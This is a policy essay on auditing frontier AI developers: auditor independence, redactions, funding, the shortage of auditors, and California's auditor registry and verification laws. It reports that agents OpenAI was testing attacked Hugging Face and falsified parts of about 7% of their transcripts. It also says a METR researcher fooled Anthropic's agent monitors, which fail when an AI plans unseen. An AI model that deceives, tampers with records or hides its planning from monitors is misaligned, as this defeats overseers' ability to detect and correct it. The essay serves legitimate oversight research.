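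In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), Mark DeFond and colleagues found no significant link between a financial auditor's income from non-audit services and its willingness to warn that a client might go out of business. Fear of lawsuits and a ruined reputation may have kept most auditors honest. If so, a ban on selling other services might achieve less than its supporters hope.

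Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that link credit-rating agencies' errors to the fees they took from issuers of securities. In one, the agency staff who monitored existing ratings were more accurate than the more business-minded staff who issued them. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

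Fees were probably only part of the reason credit ratings were wrong before the 2008 crisis. Joshua Coval and colleagues showed in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009) that small errors in estimating the risk of the underlying loans could produce very large errors in the ratings of securities built from them. An agency with no conflict of interest could have used the same models and been badly wrong. AI evaluators also work with immature methods, so they would still make some mistakes even if the way they were paid created no conflict of interest.

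### Evaluators with a desk at Anthropic

Amodei's September 2026 plan for evaluators inside frontier companies was meant to let outsiders check whether those companies had slowed down. The evaluators would verify that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished products. Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for its rivals. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Anthropic kept the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the evaluators' reports, but not to remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

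Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because an auditor given a million documents can do no more than one given none. But he worries that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to the staff drinks on Fridays may find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

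Chiodo's two concerns are hard to satisfy together, because an auditor learns why a manager ignored a warning through the same conversations in which the two get to know each other. An evaluator could have one team collect evidence inside the company and have colleagues who have never met the company's staff write the conclusions.

Both critics also distrust the redactions. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right in its first proposal to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial, not technical.

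The plan was first tested with METR, the non-profit that had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's publications.

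METR published two reports on 5 November, after about eleven weeks at Anthropic. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), partly disagreed with the company. METR accepted that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is some evidence against capture, although a dispute about a warning threshold is much less awkward for a company than a finding of serious danger.

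The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), supports the critics' worry about redactions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. But the evaluators disclosed in the report that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative, so readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is serious, because rivals could learn a lot from Anthropic's research methods, but it is also partly commercial, as Edwards had expected.

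### Who funds the evaluators

METR took no payment from Anthropic for this work, though Bot Mutiny notes that it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Forgoing a fee removes one threat to independence but leaves most of the others, and *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers its title question "No." The essay quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have to step aside.

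SE Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Anthropic has shown it is willing to choose between evaluators. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the company declined in September to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute, while promising "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but if it can turn away a government institute, a small non-profit has little reason to feel secure.

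Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to an ordinary paid audit. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture even though it thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

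The two companies also do business together. ExecutiveBiz's *Accenture, Anthropic to Jointly Develop Public Sector AI Offerings* describes a joint group that develops AI products for regulated industries and government. One example Anthropic gives is agents that help citizens use government services. A city could therefore buy such an agent from Accenture, built on a model that Accenture had also evaluated. A damaging evaluation could then hurt Accenture's own sales. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions rule out other significant business between evaluator and developer, so they appear to exclude this arrangement.

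Under Anthropic's own test of independence, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but Faculty might come to rely on this work, much as Andersen's Houston office relied on Enron even though Andersen as a whole did not.

An evaluator without a secure position can still be blunt. In 2025 Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4. Readers learned of the advice because Anthropic chose to include it in its own document about the model.

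### What a developer may cut from a report

METR's agreement with Anthropic let Anthropic redact any information that wasn't already public. In return, METR could tell readers if Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

This second right helps readers judge how much confidence a report deserves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. It came with a statement that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the conclusions. A reader who compares that statement with the one from November can see that the later report deserves less confidence, whereas without the disclosures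 the two might have looked equally well supported.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also don't make standard claims about this risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute. When an accountant redacts a client's figures, readers at least know which rules the accountant applied to them. If Cotra is right, readers of a redacted report on loss of control have to trust the evaluator's judgement about the method as well as the facts.

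### Which remedy removes which threat

| Remedy | Threat it removes or reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns the auditor | The company rewards a lenient auditor with more work | Limits on access; friendships with staff |
| A common pool pays the fees | The company uses its payments as pressure | The company can still shop for leniency if it chooses the auditor |
| Rotation | Long friendships; dependence on one client's renewals | A lenient reputation still attracts the next client |
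| A ban on other services | The auditor protects a larger business relationship | The audit fee itself |
| A waiting period before the company may hire an auditor | Staff go easy on a future employer | Pressure on the audit firm as a whole |
| A right to publish and to disclose redactions | The company quietly removes bad news | Secret evidence; an evaluator who softens a report to be invited back |

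Rotating audit firms looks like a weak safeguard on its own. Gujarat limited each firm to three years at a plant, and its auditors still filed false reports. After Enron's collapse, three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked Congress to make companies rotate their audit firms, but the 2002 reform did not require this. Rotation would also be expensive for frontier AI, because a new team might need months to learn how a developer trains and tests its models. The EU lets an auditor stay with the same online platform for up to ten years, which avoids that expense but gives auditors and platform staff time to become friends.

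A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have an independent body run a pooled fund for assessments of general-purpose AI. The fund would set minimum qualifications for assessors and list approved methods. Its design would also have to account for competition law, since rival companies would pay into it. Because "funding alone is not enough", the proposal would add further checks, such as requiring a second person to approve important decisions. The evidence from Gujarat supports that caution, because the central pool there was combined with random assignment and repeat checks.

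A smaller reform would let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. A developer could similarly pay the whole audit fee before the work starts. It then couldn't withhold money after seeing an unfavorable draft, though it could still hire a different auditor next time.

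Waiting periods before auditors can join the companies they audit pose a particular problem in AI. US law requires a company to wait a year before putting a member of its audit team in a top finance post, or else change audit firms. Accountants have many other possible employers, but someone who can assess a frontier model might find that most of the interesting jobs are at the few companies she audits, so a long ban could deter her from becoming an auditor. A ban limited to the developer she has just audited would leave her more options and still stop her from negotiating a job there while she writes the report.

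## Whether there are enough capable auditors

Rules that protect an auditor's independence do little good if no competent auditor is available. An auditor of a frontier developer needs skilled people, computing power to run the models, secure storage for confidential material, and enough money and time to finish. All of these are scarcer for frontier AI than for the systems that most firms and public bodies buy. For example, a competent statistician with 600 old applications could do much of the testing of the city's eligibility tool.

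### How many auditors there are

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a UK market of 524 companies that employ about 12,500 people and added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. But it counts only 161 UK-based assurance firms, and third-party firms are a fairly small part of the market. Many of the 12,500 presumably check their own employer's systems or sell testing software. Providers struggle to find people who know machine learning, law and technical standards. The government has set aside £11 million for new assurance methods and plans to build a profession of AI assurance.

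The organisations that examine frontier models are small. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider interview with METR's founder, Beth Barnes. She wanted a team many times larger and could raise the money for it, but couldn't find enough people, even at salaries of up to $503,000.

AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 towards the $13 million it needs for 14 staff over two years (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). AVERI mainly works on standards, so this money adds few auditors. Britain's AI Security Institute is larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in 2025. Congress allowed the institute's American counterpart, then newly founded, up to $10 million for 2024.

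Demand could quickly outgrow these numbers. A Massachusetts bill would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months, according to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026). Suppose the law covered five developers and each evaluation took six people eleven weeks, roughly what METR's work at Anthropic took in the autumn of 2026. The evaluations would need 990 person-weeks a year, or 22 people working 45 weeks each. In November METR listed 25 technical staff, not counting its leaders. One state's evaluations would therefore occupy nearly all of them, leaving few people for compliance audits or incident investigations.

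Still, 22 people is not many, and frontier developers want the same people and can pay them more. A "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI. That is about 400 times METR's 2025 budget, which was around $8.2 million according to Impala's charity-data page *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*. Checking a model costs much less than building one, so an auditor doesn't need to match a developer's spending, but it does need to come close on pay. Barnes wrote in an appeal for donations that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff, and that their soaring pay makes recruitment depend partly on fundraising.

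The companies could easily pay for more auditing. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to put at least $200 million a year on average into embedded evaluation, about 24 times METR's 2025 budget. That money would help with the shortage of auditors, but it also creates the conflicts of interest that METR avoids by taking no fee.

### What one investigation took

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much work even a short inquiry can take. It concerned the attack on Hugging Face in July by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They also used about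 $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI gave them, a sum equal to about 5% of METR's 2025 budget.

Ottenheimer (2026), in the sharply critical blog post *METR DFIR Role*, points out that the team had only 285 transcripts during its first two visits, and that OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of intrusion. The team received the full set on its third visit. Without the days added to its original schedule, it would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts, all chosen by the company under investigation.

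A deeper inquiry would need much more computing power. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Investigators might also remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. For a frontier model, this could mean repeating an expensive stage of training, which a non-profit probably couldn't afford without the developer's help.

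Auditors who hold a developer's secrets also have to protect them. METR (2026) disclosed two near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used a large amount of credit, which Ottenheimer puts at about $600,000 over three weeks. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, and it has increased its spending on security. An auditor with access to model weights would attract more determined attackers.

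Auditors often have little time before a release. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test some models, compared with several months for earlier ones. Even an AAL-1 audit, the lowest level on the Brundage scale, takes a few weeks. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed whole companies, including their internal models, and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of before each launch. This would let auditors spread their work over the year, although a company could still launch a model that no outsider had tested.

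### Whether auditors must match the developer's team

Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team should include a counterpart for every role on the developer's own team, because auditors can't check work that none of them knows how to do. Developers train models partly by rewarding good answers. An auditor who has designed such rewards might notice, for example, that a scoring rule favours answers that sound confident, whether or not they are right, but a lawyer or an accountant would probably miss it.

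Expertise also affects what an auditor can learn from staff. Chiodo considers documents nearly useless without access to staff. One person reading a million documents at two minutes each would need about 18 working years. An engineer could point out the twenty that matter in an afternoon, but only if the auditor knew what to ask for.

Chiodo's rule is probably too strict. Someone who has never built a safeguard can still test one and show that it fails one time in ten. But a gap in the team's expertise makes it harder to explain such a failure, or to find one that the developer has hidden.

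Brundage told Kahn that he wants to assemble "dream teams" of people from an audit firm, a company that tests computer security, a safety non-profit and perhaps a university. Such a team might still have nobody who had trained a frontier model, because people mostly learn to do that at the developers. Some developer staff do leave for outside groups. Benton (2026), for example, announced a move to METR in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Other hires move people between outside groups without adding to the supply of auditors. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the OpenAI inquiry, now appears on METR's staff list.

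For ordinary AI systems, a good set of questions can replace some of this expertise. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* provides interview questions for everyone involved, from managers and developers to users and the people a system affects, and a rubric for judging the system. The researchers tried these on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. But they ran the trials themselves, so it isn't clear how much a less expert auditor would have found.

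### AI systems as auditors

Three people couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days on site, because each would have had to read about 72 a day even if they did nothing else. METR therefore gave much of the analysis to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents". Its automated classifier was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scoring system from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR combined the two categories.

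Few error rates for AI auditors have been measured so far. In July 2025 Anthropic published a test in which an AI agent investigated a model with a planted hidden goal. The agent identified the goal in 13% of attempts, and pooling many attempts raised this to 42%. Newer agents are presumably better, but the low rate for single attempts is a reason not to treat one automated search that finds nothing as proof that a model has no hidden faults.

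METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that in early 2026, AI agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided their progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an opponent. On this evidence, an auditor could sensibly use agents to repeat thousands of tests or search for bugs, but shouldn't rely on them to work out whether a manager had hidden a bad result.

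METR also tested the monitoring software Anthropic uses to catch misbehaving AI agents. Over three weeks, a METR researcher acted as a misbehaving agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. So a monitor that works well on an AI that plans in writing may fail against one that can plan unseen.

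Auditors face a further problem when their tools come from the company they are auditing. METR's analysis of the Hugging Face attack used an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and METR acknowledged that its method wasn't robust to deception by that model, as Ottenheimer notes. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

A model can also mislead an auditor unintentionally. If its training has taught it to treat a certain shortcut as normal, a second copy reviewing its transcripts may not flag the shortcut. A rival company's model might catch more, but developers often train on similar data, so both models could miss the same problems. A developer would also probably refuse to send secret transcripts to a rival's servers. The auditor could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, though it might be less capable.

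Auditors can measure some of the errors made by whichever model they use to review transcripts. Suppose they add 50 doctored transcripts to the real ones, each containing a known act of cheating, and the model catches 40, so it misses about 20% of such cases. If it also correctly flags 80 real cases, the true number is probably nearer 100. This only works for kinds of cheating that the auditors thought to plant, so people still need to read a random sample of the transcripts that the model cleared.

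### Whether demand will create supply

Optimists expect a market for audits to produce auditors. Farley and Lansang (2025) draw on financial auditing to argue that the government should require AI audits by professionals, who would follow established standards under public oversight. They think an industry of such auditors could emerge without discouraging innovation. Brundage expects existing accounting and testing firms, or startups, to enter the business. Computer security is a fairly recent precedent, since many companies now pay outsiders to try to break into their systems. Salaries of half a million dollars should also attract people to train as auditors.

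The first audits under the Illinois act are due in 2028, and Irwin reports that training auditors may take longer than many expect. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the relevant skills, says very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Nat Purser of AVERI calls continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though she doesn't think the challenge is insurmountable.

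Large accounting firms could supply staff quickly and have long experience with confidential records. But Thomson Reuters warns that AI requires far more technical skill from audit staff who are used to checking samples and processes, and that firms will have to develop it or bring in specialists. A team of twelve accountants and one machine-learning specialist might satisfy the Illinois act, but it would probably be much better at finding missing signatures than badly designed tests.

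The kind of auditors the market produces also depends on what the law requires. If a developer only needs an auditor to confirm that it followed its own framework, it has little reason to pay for someone who could judge whether the framework is any good. A more demanding law would reward deeper expertise, but companies couldn't comply until enough experts were available. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill that would have the government do some of the work while private auditors build capacity. The government would have to recruit from the same small group of people, probably at much lower pay.

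## Who checks the auditors

If demand for AI audits grows faster than the number of people who can do them, some of the firms that take the work will do it badly, and their customers may not notice.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, was the first broad survey of the field. They listed 438 people from 189 organisations who did AI audits or closely related work, interviewed leading figures in ten sessions, and sent a questionnaire to contacts at all the organisations. Of the 152 people who answered, 56 had worked on an audit. Many of the rest were researchers or campaigners.

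### What auditors valued and what they did

The survey found that 82% of respondents wanted the law to require some disclosure of audit results. But when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied documentation and four linked to results. Client confidentiality explains part of this, since 16 of the 43 said they needed a right to publish and didn't have one. Of the 46 auditors who answered about consulting the people a system might harm, 19 called it critical, but only two linked to evidence that they had done it.

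Only 7% of auditors used a standard framework and set of tools, so two auditors could have tested different things in the same hiring program and both called the result an audit. Most auditors (80%) had also recommended changes that nobody then made.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues made six recommendations. Lawmakers should require independent audits against clear standards, make companies tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them, and require disclosure of the main findings so that other experts can review them. Auditors should consider harm that has already happened, using standard incident reports, and should involve the people most at risk. The paper also recommended a formal system for evaluating auditors, possibly with accreditation.

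The respondents ranked accreditation of auditors in the bottom three of 13 possible regulations, and a legal requirement for audits first. Only about a third of them were auditors, so the low ranking wasn't simply auditors protecting their trade. One likely reason is that there was nothing to accredit auditors against. An internal auditor at a social media company told the researchers that there were "literally no standards". The sample was small and mostly American. The survey also predates all the frontier AI laws, so opinion may have changed.

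### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, a bill the California Chamber of Commerce had called premature a year earlier. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering.

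An audit is covered if it assesses controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so a developer that paid for a voluntary check of its SB 53 framework would probably need a registered auditor. This broad definition matters because California had passed no audit requirement for AI by July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators had proposed several, but they removed the audit requirements from SB 53 and from a law on companion chatbots before passing those laws.

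An applicant must list the state laws it audits under, any accreditations it holds, and its standard procedure, including the basis for any claim about how accurate its methods are. The agency doesn't have to check any of this before it issues a registration number. The agency's website must warn that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors must also print the number on their advertisements, where customers could easily mistake it for an endorsement.

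The rules on conduct are more demanding. An auditor can't take a job if its relationship with the company would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable audit fee alone doesn't count. It can't check its own work, so a firm that designed a vendor's safeguards can't audit them. Its team must have the skills the audit needs. Each report must list anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gap in its access, and the auditor must keep the supporting evidence for ten years.

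Members of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and an audit firm may not punish an employee who does so. The agency may then investigate. It can remove an auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, and it can refer the case to the Attorney General.

The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the act doesn't require any official to read a sample. Enforcement depends heavily on complaints, an approach that worked badly in New York. A company won't complain about a flattering report, so the most useful complaints will probably come from the audit firm's own staff.

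Licensed accountants must also register, but they can satisfy the rules on independence and the contents of reports by following their own profession's standards. If the agency decides an accountant has broken the act, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. This arrangement spares accountants a second set of standards, but the board's investigators may know little about AI.

The act is unclear about whether uninvited auditors must register. It defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, but the ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person". A graduate student who attacks a chatbot to test its legally required safeguards might wonder whether she needs to register. The agency could settle the question with a one-sentence regulation.

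### What the bill lost on the way

Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from accepting a job with a company within 12 months of finishing its audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the 12 months before the audit.

The enacted text bars people from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit, so a lead auditor could start negotiating a job there days after signing a favourable report. It keeps the 12-month rule on past employment only for people who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or took a material part in it. For example, someone who built a developer's safeguards must wait 12 months before auditing them, but someone who worked in its sales office need not wait.

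The legislators also postponed the start from 2027 to 2029. In return, they added the general test for conflicts of interest and the power to remove an auditor, so the final act is weaker in only some respects.

The scheme's funding is uncertain. The agency estimated that the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The agency can charge auditors enough to cover its reasonable costs. If 100 auditors registered and the scheme cost $5 million a year, each would owe $50,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford much more easily than a small non-profit.

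### Standards for a smaller group of auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 on the same day. It concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), auditors that California will designate as experts in assessing AI risk. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for suspending them, for example over a conflict of interest, a misleading report or poor cybersecurity. An IVO can take payment from the company it assesses if the fee is a reasonable market rate and doesn't depend on the result.

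No company has to hire an IVO, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. An audit that follows the state's standards could still help a developer in court, where it is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm.

The summer version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to set standards for auditors. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final version gives the work to the agency, which must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, but they will help decide who is fit to audit their employers.

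Virginia's bill, as introduced, would have had a state agency license IVOs, with an advisory board to help license and audit them (Virginia Public Access Project, 2026). The version in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) only orders a legislative commission to study whether such a framework is feasible. If the commission favours the framework, it will also consider whether IVOs need a licence and which agency should issue it (BillTrack50).

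### Six ways to check an auditor

We can compare the options using the city's eligibility tool. An auditor must confirm that the tool wrongly refuses no more than 0.5% of eligible applicants, which takes about 600 test applications without an error. To save time, she runs only 300, finds no errors and reports that the tool meets the limit.

| Check on the auditor | How it works | Would it catch her? |
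|---|---|---|
| Register | Officials list auditors and receive complaints | Only if someone already suspects her |
| Accreditation | A higher body examines her firm's methods and some of its files | Perhaps, if this file is in the sample |
| Professional licence | She passes exams and can lose the right to practise | Not by itself, but she has more to lose |
| Inspection of finished audits | An official reopens the file | Yes, if the inspector picks this audit |
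| Liability | People who relied on the report can sue her | Only after someone is harmed and finds out why |
| Publication | She publishes her methods and, where possible, her data | Yes, if a competent reader looks |

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. National accreditation bodies assess certifiers against standards like this one, partly by watching them work, and also evaluate each other. But a firm could meet the standard, and correctly certify that the vendor's procedures are in order, without running any applications through the eligibility tool. The city needs the tool itself tested, and this accreditation doesn't show that a firm can do that.

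In its 2025 roadmap, the British government starts with individual auditors but considers it too early to certify them. It plans to bring interested groups together to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need, which could later become the basis for certification. *Going pro* (2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, considers how AI assurance might become a profession.

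Making auditing a licensed profession could change an auditor's incentives considerably. If she would lose her licence for reporting on 300 tests, she has less reason to worry about displeasing a client and can tell him that the rules don't allow it. But licensing would also keep people out when there are already too few auditors, and an exam on current testing methods could be out of date before the first candidates finish studying for it.

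Inspection is the most direct way to find the mistake, because the inspector can count the test applications. Gujarat's repeat checks on pollution readings worked in much the same way. Publication takes less work, since a statistician can quickly see the problem if the auditor reports how many tests she ran.

Publishing may also help good auditors. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked people to name the best auditors, every individual named by several respondents had published at least one audit. This is weak evidence, since people can't easily name an auditor whose work they have never seen. Auditors of frontier models have to keep some of their most important tests secret, so someone with permission to read them has to inspect them.

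### Eight visits to an implant factory

An officially approved checker can fail badly, as one did in Europe's system for medical devices. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, was the notified body, or approved checker, for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

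PIP was filling many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, which its staff hid before the auditors' visits. The French regulator discovered the fraud at an inspection in March 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing too often. By then perhaps 400,000 women around the world had received PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland had official approval and trained staff. It missed the fraud because every visit was the same kind of check, which PIP knew how to prepare for. Purchase records might well have exposed PIP, since it was buying far too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. An AI auditor could likewise compare a developer's computing bills with its list of training runs.

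In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies, which certify medical devices, had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices or business records unless they had evidence that something was wrong. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found one of them, TÜV Rheinland, negligent, eleven years after the PIP breast implant fraud was discovered.

The EU has since made notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. Teams from the European Commission and other member states now help assess the notified bodies, so a national authority no longer judges them alone. These stricter checks reduced the number of approved bodies. When the new medical device regulation took full effect in May 2021, only about 20 bodies had approval under it. In 2023, the EU gave makers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates. AI has fewer qualified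 auditors, so suddenly tightening the checks on them could cause even longer delays.

### What inspectors find in finished audits

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a US regulator whose largest task is to inspect finished financial audits. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal, and it is the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for frontier AI. It inspects audit firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it must publish a report each time. Audit firms don't choose their inspectors, and the PCAOB's money comes mainly from a fee on public companies and brokers rather than from the firms.

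Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency at the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

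A deficiency here means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the accounts might still have been correct. Inspectors also choose most audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Even so, in 2023 inspectors found serious gaps in about a quarter of the Big Four audits they inspected, although these firms employ licensed professionals who work to detailed standards and can be sued. AI auditors have weaker standards and mostly no licences, so their work is probably no better.

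The figures don't show clearly whether inspection improves audits. The combined deficiency rate for the Big Four was 12% in 2020, rose to 26% in 2022 and 2023, and then fell, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). These shifts may reflect changes in the quality of the audits or in how strict the inspectors were.

### Why the chain of checkers can end

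If an inspector has to check the auditor, someone presumably has to check the inspector, and so on. Each checker can work from a sample, which limits the extra work. Suppose a second body repeats 20% of all audits, a third repeats 20% of the second body's checks, and the chain never ends. The extra work is 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 and so on, which adds up to 25% of the work of the original audits.

A long series of checkers is little use if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose three checkers each miss half of all bad audits. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a bad audit one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If they all read the same paperwork, they may all miss the same half, and the second and third checkers add nothing. Real checkers fall somewhere between these extremes, so adding a different kind of check is usually better than adding another of the same kind.

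An auditor could test a frontier developer's safeguard, and an inspector could reopen one audit in five and repeat some of the attacks. Outside researchers could attack the public version of the model, and employees could report anything they had seen the company hide. The developer could fool one of these groups fairly easily, but fooling all of them would be much harder.

The chain of checks can then end with a body that answers to the public, such as an agency whose head a legislature can question and a government can dismiss. People accept this body's decisions, even though it can be wrong, because they can change who makes them and because courts and voters don't depend on the audit industry for income. In New York, for example, the State Comptroller, whom voters elect separately, found problems in the posted hiring audits that the city had missed.

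### When the last body weakens

Audited firms may try to influence whichever body is last in the chain of oversight, and the PCAOB is a current test of what happens when they do. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced nearly all of its board. Financial penalties on auditors fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

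The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* set out a 9.4% budget cut, to $362.1 million, and a reduction in staff from 864 to 817. The board has approved $350 million for 2027, which the SEC must still clear, according to Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026). The board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

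The PCAOB has also dropped a check on the largest audit firms. A rule approved in 2024 would have required any firm that audited more than 100 companies to have at least one outsider exercise independent judgement about its quality controls (Accounting Today, *SEC approves PCAOB quality control standard*). The PCAOB removed this requirement in September 2026, partly to reduce costs (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC approved the change on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

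The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, defends the PCAOB's smaller budget as "a crucial check on the considerable authority that the Board holds over audit firms", in a statement quoted in CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). He has a point, because an unsupervised inspector could also abuse its power. But the weakness of ending the chain with a public body is that the power elected officials have to remove a bad inspector also lets them weaken a good one.

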